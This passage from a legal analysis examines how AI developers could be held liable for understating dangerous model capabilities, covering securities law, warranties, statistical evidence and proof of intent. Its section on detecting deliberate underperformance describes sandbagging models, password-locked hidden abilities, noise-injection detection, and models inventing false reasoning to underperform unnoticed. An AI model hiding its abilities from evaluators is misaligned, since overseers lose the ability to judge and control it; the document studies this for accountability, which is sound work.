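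In this lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs treat the companies' warnings as true and do not allege that the companies understated what their models can do. They write that "Defendants have been frank about where this leaves us as a society" and cite, among other things, Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If such admissions help the plaintiffs win, a cautious company lawyer may advise saying less about a model's dangers, which would make concealment more tempting.

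Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

Other states have sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, including children. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed a complaint in June 2026 that seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable as well as the company. It includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and asks for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued in October.

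### Rule 10b-5

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Rule 10b-5 bans fraud in connection with buying or selling a security. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC must prove scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness) but not that any investor relied on the statement or lost money. Investors who sue for damages must prove all three.

A developer writes a system card mainly for customers and researchers, but investors may still be able to sue over it. In *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), a federal appeals court held that even drug advertisements in medical journals could meet the securities fraud rule's requirement of a connection with trading, if financial analysts used them to value the company. Analysts have at least as much reason to read the system card for an AI company's main product as they had to read those advertisements.

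The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over an omission only if it makes another statement misleading. A developer that published no cyber results would therefore be hard to sue under this rule, but it would be much more exposed if it published the cyber tests its model failed and left out one it passed.

Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a court can presume that investors who traded a listed company's shares in an efficient market relied on its public statements, because the share price reflected those statements. Thousands of investors can then sue together even if few of them read the system card. Investors in a private company normally have to prove their own reliance.

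### Section 11 and the Anthropic listing

A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the law required it to include. Buyers usually do not have to prove that the defendant intended to deceive them or acted recklessly, or that they relied on the falsehood or omission.

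A company has almost no defence if its offering document was materially wrong, even if everyone involved was honest. Directors and the banks that manage the offering are also liable, but they can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. The banks therefore have a reason to ask about an AI developer's test results before they sell its shares.

Anthropic became subject to this law through its share offering in November 2026. It sold the shares at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering covered 980 million shares, raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to 444's *Rekordösszegű részvénykibocsátással megy tőzsdére az Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sold about another $26 billion of shares directly to investors, who probably cannot sue under section 11 if that sale was a private placement.

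The listing also made class actions under Rule 10b-5 easier and obliged Anthropic to report regularly to the SEC. Google and Meta had been in the same position for years, and SpaceX since it went public in June. OpenAI had no plans to list before 2027, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic định giá 1.500 tỷ USD trong đợt chào bán cổ phiếu* (2026), so its investors would have to rely mainly on Rule 10b-5 and state law.

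Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's prospectus hid a capability. It contained 93 pages of risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and several of them are about the limits of testing:

- Models may notice that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and new abilities may go undetected until after release (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*).
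- Anthropic cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).
- Models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could bring "regulatory intervention" and harm the business (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

The prospectus also disclosed that four Anthropic models had hacked other organisations' systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

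The blogger thezvi still found the document too reassuring, arguing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and treated the problem of controlling AI as an ordinary business matter. That criticism concerns tone and emphasis, whereas a section 11 claim would have to identify a specific material fact that the document misstated or left out.

Warnings like these would help a company that had honestly missed a capability, because investors had been told this might happen, but they give much less protection to a company that already knows about the capability. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, because it had referred them to general warnings about privacy problems without disclosing a flaw it had already found in its Google+ network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a developer could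 mislead investors by warning that dangerous abilities "may" go undetected when its staff had already detected one.

Section 11 applies only if the registration statement was false or misleading when it took effect, so an ability that Anthropic discovered in December could not make the November prospectus false. Buyers must also be able to trace their shares to that registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). This becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling, on the same exchange, shares that the statement doesn't cover.

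### Whether understatement harms investors

Most securities cases involve companies that made themselves look better than they were. A developer that understates a capability may be hiding good news, since a more capable model can earn more money. But it also hides the risk that regulators will delay or restrict the model. Whether investors lose money depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a developer's shares trade at $83 after it reports that its new model cannot attack hardened computer systems, even though its tests showed that the model can. The figures in this example are invented.

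| | Regulatory risk dominates | Commercial value dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales from the capability | +$10 | +$30 |
| Expected cost of delays, restrictions and liability | −$25 | −$25 |
| What the share would be worth if investors knew | $68 | $88 |
| Who lost | Buyers, who paid $15 too much | Sellers, who received $5 too little |

Buyers who overpaid can sue under section 11 or Rule 10b-5, depending on where the false statement appeared. Sellers who received too little can sue only under Rule 10b-5.

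A company that plays down good news can be liable to shareholders who sell as a result. In April 1964, Texas Gulf Sulphur issued a press release playing down rumours that it had found a large ore deposit in Ontario. Four days later it announced a major discovery. Courts later held it liable to some shareholders who had sold too cheaply because of the first release. An AI developer that called a breakthrough unremarkable to avoid a safety review could similarly harm shareholders who sold.

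Regulatory costs can be substantial, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 and the delays to OpenAI's Astra showed. A reasonable investor would probably want to know if a company's next main product had a capability likely to bring similar regulatory treatment. The same capability in a minor research model might be immaterial to a company worth $1.5 trillion.

As a developer could point out, concealing a capability may help its shareholders at first, because it can release the model earlier and sell more of it. Once someone discovers the deception, the share price might fall because of fines, lawsuits and lost trust as well as the capability itself, and the two sides would dispute how much of the fall investors can recover. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must link their loss to what the company hid, whereas under section 11 the company must prove that something else caused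 the fall.

Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days in September 2015, after US regulators revealed that the company had rigged its cars to cheat in emissions tests. Investors were reacting to the likely cost of penalties and repairs, which the company had been risking all along. If an AI developer concealed what its model can do, its investors could likewise argue that it hid the risk of a large loss if the truth leaked. The capability's commercial value might do little to offset that loss.

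Proving why a share price fell is often difficult. Soon after Anthropic's listing, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. In early trading the same day, Anthropic's shares fell below $83 for the first time, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. The timing alone does not establish that the report caused the fall or that Anthropic had misled anyone. No investor lawsuit over an understated AI capability was publicly known by early December.

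### Warranties and indemnities

A customer can also ask the developer for a warranty or an indemnity. A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement about the model is true. If the statement is false, the customer can usually claim damages without proving intent or negligence. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit by someone whose systems the model attacked.

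Irvin, Pryor, Chang and Wiley, a group of US lawyers, proposed a warranty against sandbagging in an article for the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*. They were mainly concerned with model sandbagging. According to a summary by Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the developer would promise four things:

1. It has done nothing in developing the model that "induces, enables or permits" sandbagging.
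2. It has not become aware, through its own tests or from others, that the model has sandbagged or can do so.
3. It has not deployed a model that sandbags.
4. It has reasonable safeguards to detect, investigate and correct sandbagging.

The first two promises would also cover some deliberate concealment. A developer would break the first by training its model to fail a dangerous-capability test, and the second by discovering that the model had failed on purpose and selling it without telling the customer. Neither promise would cover a developer that left a high score out of its report, because the model would not have underperformed. A customer worried about that would need a separate promise that the developer had disclosed the model's best result in every relevant test.

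Warranties normally make sellers liable for things they know more about than buyers do, but when a model hides an ability, the seller may know no more about it than the buyer. Irvin and his co-authors reply that the parties can also use a warranty to decide in advance who bears a loss that neither of them understands.

Gilbert + Tobin doubt that developers could honestly give this assurance. If every advanced model is capable of sandbagging, building one unavoidably "enables" it, which makes the first promise false. The second is also doubtful, because a company can hardly claim to be unaware of the possibility after warning investors that its models may behave differently under evaluation. Training does not solve this. In tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, it reduced covert misbehaviour by the model o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%, but the improvement weakened when the model received further training.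 The developer could also blame any later sandbagging on a customer that had adapted the model to its own needs.

A developer would more readily sign a promise limited to what it knows, but that limit would reward it for not looking for the problem. The fourth promise partly corrects this by requiring reasonable efforts to detect it. The customer would then have to prove what reasonable testing involves, probably with the help of experts who disagree with one another.

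An indemnity that applies regardless of what the developer knew avoids that dispute, but a developer is unlikely to offer an unlimited one if insurers cannot cover the largest losses. Business contracts commonly cap the seller's liability, although California law does not let a company use such a clause to escape liability for its own fraud. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but ordinary users have to accept the standard ones. A hospital or power company that the model attacks normally has no contract with the developer, so it could not sue on the warranty.

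## Showing that a model could do more than was reported

Before asking whether a developer meant to deceive anyone, an investigator has to show that its model could do more than the developer reported. That requires five facts:

- which version of the model the developer tested
- how hard it tried to elicit the model's abilities
- what the test measured
- what the developer reported
- what its other tests had shown by the date of the report.

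A published report seldom contains all of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers following it would state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty.

The safeguards matter because a model that refuses dangerous questions can score badly on tests that include them, even if it could answer correctly. Removing the safeguards doesn't always raise the score, though. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did better on two such tests with its safeguards than without, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. An investigator therefore needs results with and without the safeguards.

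### The records

Most of the evidence is in records that the developer keeps for its own use:

- **Test logs** contain the settings, the model's answers and the score for each task.
- **Version identifiers** tie a score to one saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint.
- **Drafts of the report** can reveal that a figure changed or disappeared before publication.
- **Internal dashboards** indicate which results staff could see, and when.
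- **Messages to outside evaluators** record which version the company gave them and what it told them about its safeguards.

The law requires developers to keep only some of these records. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. California requires developers to keep any information they redact from a published document for five years, but this rule doesn't cover test results that were never in the document.

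New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, went further. According to National Law Review, it required developers to keep information on specific tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments replaced the Act's safety protocol, which had to detail testing procedures, with a framework like California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same five-year rule for redacted information. The duty to keep repeatable test records may not have survived the amendments.

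Some test results are never recorded. For example, an engineer may run a quick test, save nothing and tell a manager the result in person. Computing bills, stored model files and chat messages may still prove that a test took place, but they rarely show the score. An investigator would then depend on someone who saw the result.

The consequences of deleting records depend on when and why they were deleted. A US company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to deprive the other side of them, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. If it loses them through carelessness, the court can only take milder steps to repair the harm. Routine deletion before anyone expected a case normally brings no such penalty, although a developer with a legal duty to keep the records would still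 have broken that duty.

### An example: 30% against 55%

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 30 of 100 tasks that test hazardous knowledge. An investigator then finds an internal run in which the model solved 55 of 100 comparable tasks.

Some difference is normal, because a model rarely gets exactly the same score on two sets of tasks. The standard error measures how much the difference between two scores typically varies by chance. For two independent sets of tasks it is:

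√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

Dividing the 25-point gap by the standard error gives a z-score of about 3.7. If the model's true success rate had been the same in both runs, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 4,500 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 38 points.

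The figure of one in 4,500 accounts only for luck. The two runs may have differed for many other reasons, so the figure is not the probability that the developer is innocent.

The calculation also assumes that each task is a separate test of ability. If the 100 tasks were ten problems with ten variants each, a model that solved one variant would probably solve most of the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between variants of the same problem, the standard error nearly doubles to 13 points and the z-score falls to 1.9, just below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

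The investigator also needs the results of every run, not just the two that differ most. Suppose the model's true success rate was 42.5% and the developer ran 20 tests of 100 tasks each. By chance alone, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 18 percentage points on average, and by 25 or more roughly 5% of the time. A developer that published only the lowest score without mentioning the others would still have been misleading.

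Even a real gap may not prove that the model crossed a threshold. Suppose the developer's policy requires extra safeguards once the model can solve half of such tasks. The 95% confidence interval around the internal score of 55% runs from about 45% to 65%, so the true rate could be below 50%. The investigator's case would be easier to prove if the policy referred to the measured score, which is above 50%.

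### Innocent explanations for the gap

Different tools, repeated attempts or a later version of the model could each explain a score higher than the one reported, without deception. If the model had an independent 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, two attempts would raise its score to 51% and three to 66%. Real gains are usually smaller, because the model can't solve some tasks however many attempts it gets.

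McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 larger budgets of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and let them submit more than one answer. The table gives the average gains on four benchmarks, in percentage points.

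| Benchmark | Going from the usual token budget to a larger one | Allowing repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 |

The gains from a larger budget varied greatly between models on the first two benchmarks, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. None of the benchmarks tests hazardous biology, so the figures indicate only how large such effects can be.

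Feedback made a particularly large difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated answers added 9.3 points without feedback, but 25.2 points when the software indicated whether each answer was right. That larger gain alone is as large as the gap in the example. A developer whose internal run used such feedback could fairly argue that the 55% overstates what a criminal could get from the model, because the criminal would have nobody to mark the answers.

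A single setting can have a similar effect. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B scored 76.7% on a mathematics competition with its step-by-step reasoning mode on and 33.3% with it off. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the same model did better with reasoning off. An expert therefore can't assume that a setting that raises a model's score on one test will also raise it on another.

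The two sets of tasks may also be less comparable than they look. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy fell by about 25 points when models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. If the published test required written answers and the internal one was multiple choice, the difference in format could explain the whole gap.

What the gap means for the developer's report depends on what the logs reveal about the internal run:

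| The internal run used | What follows |
|---|---|
| The same version and conditions, before the report | The reported 30% does not represent what the developer had found |
| The same version with better tools or more attempts, before the report | Both scores may be accurate, but 30% was not the model's limit |
| A later version of the model | The run proves little about the version in the report |
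| The same version without safeguards | The reported score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge |

The exact wording of a report matters as much as the scores, because a developer's conclusion can be false even when different elicitation explains why two scores differ. "The model solved 30% of the tasks in one attempt without tools" may be accurate whatever the internal run found, but "The model can solve no more than 30% of these tasks" is false if the same version had already solved 55% with better tools.

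### Independent retesting

An independent tester can separate some of these explanations by testing the reported version and a later version with both sets of tools, keeping other conditions the same. If both versions score about 30% with the basic tools and 55% with the better ones, the tools explain the gap. If the reported version scores 30% and the later version scores 55% with either set of tools, further training explains it.

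The result is most damaging to the developer if the reported version scores about 55% even under the conditions described in the report. The tester would still have to rule out a fault in the original test, such as broken software or a marking scheme that rejected correct answers.

Retesting is possible only if the developer kept the right checkpoint. A digital fingerprint of the file can confirm that the checkpoint is the original, but only if someone recorded the fingerprint at the time. The checkpoint can't have learned anything since, but if a tester lets it search the web, it may find answers published later.

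Outside testers often have too little access to reach a firm conclusion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester can only send the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internal workings and train it on their own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to those workings and more control over the training.

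Black-box results depend heavily on how well the tester can draw out the model's abilities. Training the model further gives a more reliable estimate of the most it can do, but this requires deeper access. Such access also makes trade secrets easier to steal, so developers have a legitimate reason to limit it. The European Commission can demand deep access for its own evaluations. In a US lawsuit, a private claimant would normally have to ask a court to order it, and the court could restrict the testing to protect the developer's secrets.

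Outside testers also often have too little time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but external testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer evaluation before release, the developer may change the model, so that the results describe a different version from the one it releases.

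A high score in a retest is stronger evidence than a low one. If the model solves the tasks under properly controlled conditions, it can solve them under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to elicit it. An honest developer therefore can't fully clear itself by pointing to a low score from an outside tester.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

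Retesting can also fail if the model underperforms deliberately, or if the developer has trained it to hide an ability until someone enters a password. In 2024 Tice and colleagues proposed detecting this by adding random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but if the model is hiding an ability, the noise may disrupt the hiding before it destroys the ability, so the score rises.

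They compared each model's best score at any noise level with its score without noise. The average improvement was at most 14% for ordinary models and between 18% and more than 900% for sandbagging ones. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical reason this can work. A model may hide its ability only when it recognises a particular trigger, and adding noise may stop it from recognising that trigger. The noise can then expose an ability that no behavioural test of the unchanged model would reveal.

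Later results were less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers trained five models, two of which hid abilities unless they received a password, and another team had to identify those two. The other team classified only one of the five models correctly in a first round of 160 person-hours, and two in a second round, when it could also train the models.

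After the contest, the researchers tried adding noise to the models. On average, scores rose by about 9% on tasks where the models were underperforming and by about 4% where they were performing well, but the results overlapped too much for a reliable test. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that the method also requires access to the weights. Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable alternative either. The same paper cites an experiment in which advanced models underperformed without detection 16–36% of the time by inventing false reasoning.

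Training worked better than noise at bringing out hidden abilities. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that task. But it also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points. On a cybersecurity test, training raised one sandbagging model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. An investigator who treated all 35 points as hidden ability would have greatly overstated the concealment.

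This experiment resembles the legal problem because one team deliberately trained models to fool evaluators, as a dishonest developer might. But it was too small to provide error rates for court, and models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to may behave differently. Even a clear positive result would show only that the model did better after someone altered it. The investigator would need the training records to find out whether the developer had caused the underperformance.

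### Capabilities discovered after release

An honest report can look false later because users find better prompts, build better tools or spend more on computing. An early testing set-up for FrontierMath allowed 100,000 tokens per problem, and a later one commonly allowed a million. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed ten million, scores rose further. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

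A developer that reported a score at the usual testing budget of its time may have been honest, even if the same model later did much better. Such gaps may become more common, since newer models generally score higher at large budgets and small-budget tests can miss more of what they can do.

A fair retest would use the checkpoint from the time of the report and only methods that were available then. The parties might disagree about what "available" means. For example, the developer's engineers may already have been using a technique that outside experts didn't publish until a year later. In that case, the developer couldn't object that a retest using the technique relies on hindsight, at least if it had claimed to have tested the model thoroughly.

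A later discovery can still be useful evidence. If users find within days of release that a model can do something its developer had called impossible, an investigator has good reason to ask for the original logs. A quick discovery alone doesn't prove that the developer had seen the ability, because millions of users will try things that a small testing team did not.

Developers can protect themselves by stating the limits of their tests. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers specify what evidence would disprove a report's conclusions and predict how performance might change in the near future. A developer would be in a much stronger position if it had reported a score of 30% under stated conditions and warned that better tools would probably raise it than if it had written that the model lacked the ability.

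The hindsight defence covers a statement only as of the date the developer made it. If a developer honestly reports 30% in January, measures 55% on the same model in June, and tells a regulator in July that 30% is still the model's limit, the investigator should compare the July statement with the June result.

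## Proving that the developer knew

A retest can show that a model could solve 55% of a set of tasks when its developer had reported 30%, but not what the developer believed when it wrote the report. That belief is irrelevant under some laws, but under others it is the hardest part of the case to prove.

| Law | State of mind that the enforcer must prove | Is an honest but negligent developer liable? |
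|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 (deception) | None | Yes |
| Securities Act, section 11 (claim against the company that issued the shares) | None | Yes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law (practice likely to deceive) | None | Yes |
| SB 53 | None, but good faith and reasonableness together are a defence | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Negligence or intent | Yes |
| False Claims Act | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | No |
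| Rule 10b-5 | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1519 (altered records) | Knowledge, plus intent to obstruct or influence a federal matter | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 (false statements) | Knowledge that the statement was false, plus wilfulness | No |

Enforcers rarely have direct proof of what someone was thinking, so they usually ask a court to infer it from messages, records and conduct. A few US judgments determine how far such inferences can go.

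### Honest belief and vague terms

Descriptions of dangerous capabilities are often vague. Experts can disagree about whether a model gives "expert-level" help or has long-range autonomy, so a developer accused of lying may argue that its statement was true on a reasonable reading.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that a company isn't liable under the False Claims Act if a reasonable person could have read the rule its way. Medicaid and Medicare, two public health insurance programmes, often pay a pharmacy no more than its "usual and customary" price for a drug. SuperValu and Safeway gave customers discounts but reported their higher retail prices. A lower court had ruled for both companies because a reasonable person could have taken "usual and customary" to mean the retail price.

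The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the test is what the company itself believed when it submitted the claim, not what a reasonable person might have believed or what the company came to think later. The people suing had evidence that both companies thought the discounted prices were the right ones and tried to hide them from regulators.

The Court also explained the Act's three kinds of knowledge. A company has actual knowledge if it is aware that its claim is false. It is deliberately ignorant if it is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoids checking. It shows reckless disregard if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway.

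Suppose a developer certifies to a government buyer that its model lacks long-range autonomy, but internal emails show that its staff thought otherwise. A narrower definition that its lawyers devise after the lawsuit begins would not protect it. The pharmacies argued that they had at most misstated the law, which traditional fraud rules do not cover, but the Court answered that their claims implied facts about their prices. Similarly, a statement that a model is below a threshold implies facts about the model, even if the meaning of the threshold is open to dispute.

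The judgment also protects a developer that sincerely held an unreasonable view and was not conscious of a serious risk of being wrong, because it did not act "knowingly" under the False Claims Act. That developer would still lose under SB 53, because the good-faith exception in AGORA's text requires the statement to be reasonable as well as honest.

### Wilful blindness

A developer that suspects its model is dangerous may choose not to find out. US courts can treat this choice as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a civil patent case.

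Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any US patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion. The Court held that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind, because it met two conditions:

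- It believed there was a high probability that the fact existed.
- It took deliberate action to avoid learning of the fact.

Neither recklessness nor indifference to a known risk meets this test. The Court gave particular weight to what Pentalpha had kept from its lawyer, and could see no motive for withholding this except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". An AI developer would be in a similar position if it commissioned an outside evaluation, hid the tools its own engineers used from the evaluators, and then cited the low score as reassurance.

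Justice Kennedy argued in dissent that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is untrue. He also suggested that blame may depend on why someone stayed ignorant. This is relevant to AI because a developer might skip a test that is expensive or dangerous to run.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* noted that the ruling could extend to all federal criminal cases that require knowledge. Nearly every federal appeals court had already accepted the doctrine in criminal cases. Deliberate ignorance is easier to prove under the False Claims Act, which requires awareness of only a substantial risk, not a high probability.

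### Investors' complaints

A 1995 statute requires investors who sue for fraud to set out facts in their complaint that support a "strong inference" of scienter, the state of mind that fraud requires. It also usually stops them from demanding the company's internal records until a judge has accepted the complaint.

In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court required judges to compare the inference of guilt with plausible innocent explanations. The investors' complaint survives only if a reasonable person would find the inference of guilt "cogent and at least as compelling" as any innocent explanation, so an equally compelling innocent explanation does not defeat it.

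A complaint that relied only on the gap between 30% and 55% would probably fail, because better tools or a later version of the model would explain the gap at least as well as fraud. The complaint would be much stronger if a former employee recalled presenting the 55% result to the executive who signed the report. The judge has to consider all the allegations together, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2007) explained, so several weak facts can add up to a strong inference.

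Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, argued that its chief executive had no financial motive to lie. The Court accepted that motive can be relevant but did not require investors to allege one. The strong-inference requirement does not apply when the SEC sues.

### Opinions that leave out contrary facts

A cautious developer may write "We believe that the model does not reach our Critical threshold" instead of stating this as fact. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) considered such statements in *Omnicare*, a section 11 case about a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes.

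A sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it may imply that the company made a serious inquiry or knew certain facts. If that is untrue and the company does not disclose it, the opinion misleads by omission. Knowing one contrary fact is not enough to make the opinion misleading, because a reasonable investor does not expect every fact to support an opinion.

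Suppose a developer ran 20 comparable tests and only one suggested that the model was dangerous. The developer could probably leave that result out of a prospectus and still give its opinion that the model is safe. Leaving it out would be much more serious if the other 19 tests had used broken software, because investors would assume that the opinion was based on working tests.

*Omnicare* therefore makes a company's knowledge relevant even under section 11, where state of mind otherwise does not matter. Several appeals courts have applied the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

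### Adding up what employees know

US courts disagree about whether a prosecutor or claimant can prove that a company knew its report was false by combining what one employee knew about a test score with what another knew about the report.

The leading case for combining employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. A customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide their work into small parts and could otherwise plead ignorance of things their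 employees collectively knew.

The case supports the doctrine less strongly than this suggests. The jury could combine what different employees knew about the duty to report, but it also had to find wilfulness, either in an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference". There was also evidence that individual employees knew everything relevant. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately failed to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury still acquitted that head teller and a colleague of aiding the bank's offence, but it convicted the bank.

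Later courts have often refused to add together what different employees knew in fraud cases. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected this method of proving knowledge under the False Claims Act. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that scienter in a securities case depends on the state of mind of the individuals who made or approved the statement.

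A middle position sometimes allows investors to infer fraud without naming the guilty person. When *Tellabs* returned to the Seventh Circuit in 2008, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors could infer fraud because somebody senior enough to know the truth must have approved the announcement. The same inference would be reasonable if an AI developer announced that its main product could not find software vulnerabilities while half its engineers were using it to do so. The inference would be much weaker for a single score on a specialised test.

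### Four versions of the example

Suppose a developer writes that its model "can solve no more than 30%" of a set of hazardous-knowledge tasks and therefore could not give expert-level help with a biological weapon, but the same version could solve 55% with ordinary tools and could give such help. For the table, suppose also that the statement was material and that the developer made it in a setting that the relevant law covers, such as a prospectus for section 11 or a paid government contract for the False Claims Act.

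| Law | The signatory saw both scores | Only a junior team saw 55% | Managers forbade stronger tests | The model sandbagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 11 | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Article 101 | Applies | Probably applies | Applies | Applies if the developer was negligent |
| SB 53 | Applies | Depends on how carefully the company collected its results | Very probably applies | Usually does not apply, because of the exception |
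| False Claims Act | Applies | Disputed | Applies if managers were aware of a substantial risk | Does not apply without warning signs |
| Rule 10b-5 | Applies | Disputed | Probably applies | Does not apply without warning signs |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Applies if the signatory knew that lying was unlawful | Probably does not apply | Possible, but hard to prove | Does not apply |

**The executive who signed saw both scores.** Her best defence is that she honestly thought the 55% run was invalid, for example because the answers had leaked into the model's training data. That belief would normally be enough under the False Claims Act and the criminal statute. SB 53's exception would protect the company only if the belief was also reasonable. A note written at the time, explaining why the team discarded the run, would help show that it was.

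More careful wording, such as "30% in one attempt without tools", could also protect her from a charge under section 1001, but not from the laws that cover half-truths.

**Only a junior team saw the higher score.** The executive believed what she signed, and the team may never have read the report. Laws that require no guilty state of mind still apply. Under Article 101, the Commission could argue that a company with no system for collecting its own test results was negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, that a company can infringe the rules intentionally or negligently even if its management did not know. The Commission would probably rely on the same principle.

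SB 53 does not specify whose good faith counts. If an executive had asked every team for its results and one team overlooked the request, the good-faith exception would probably protect the company. Protection would be less likely if nobody had asked, or if the company's published framework promised a complete review that never took place.

A fraud case would depend on whether the court was willing to combine what different employees knew. The case would be simpler if an engineer had deliberately hidden the 55% score from the executive so that she would sign a false report to the government, because the engineer would have had both the knowledge and the intent. Federal law lets prosecutors charge a person who wilfully causes an innocent person to commit a forbidden act. The company could also be liable if the engineer was acting within the scope of his job and partly for the company's benefit.

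**Managers forbade stronger tests.** Here, nobody at the company had seen a score of 55%, but an outside tester later obtained it from the same version of the model. To prove wilful blindness, the enforcer would need evidence that the managers thought a high score very likely. That evidence could be a warning from engineers, or an earlier model's large improvement with the same tools. The ban would be the deliberate action that *Global-Tech* also requires, though merely leaving a test out of the budget might not be.

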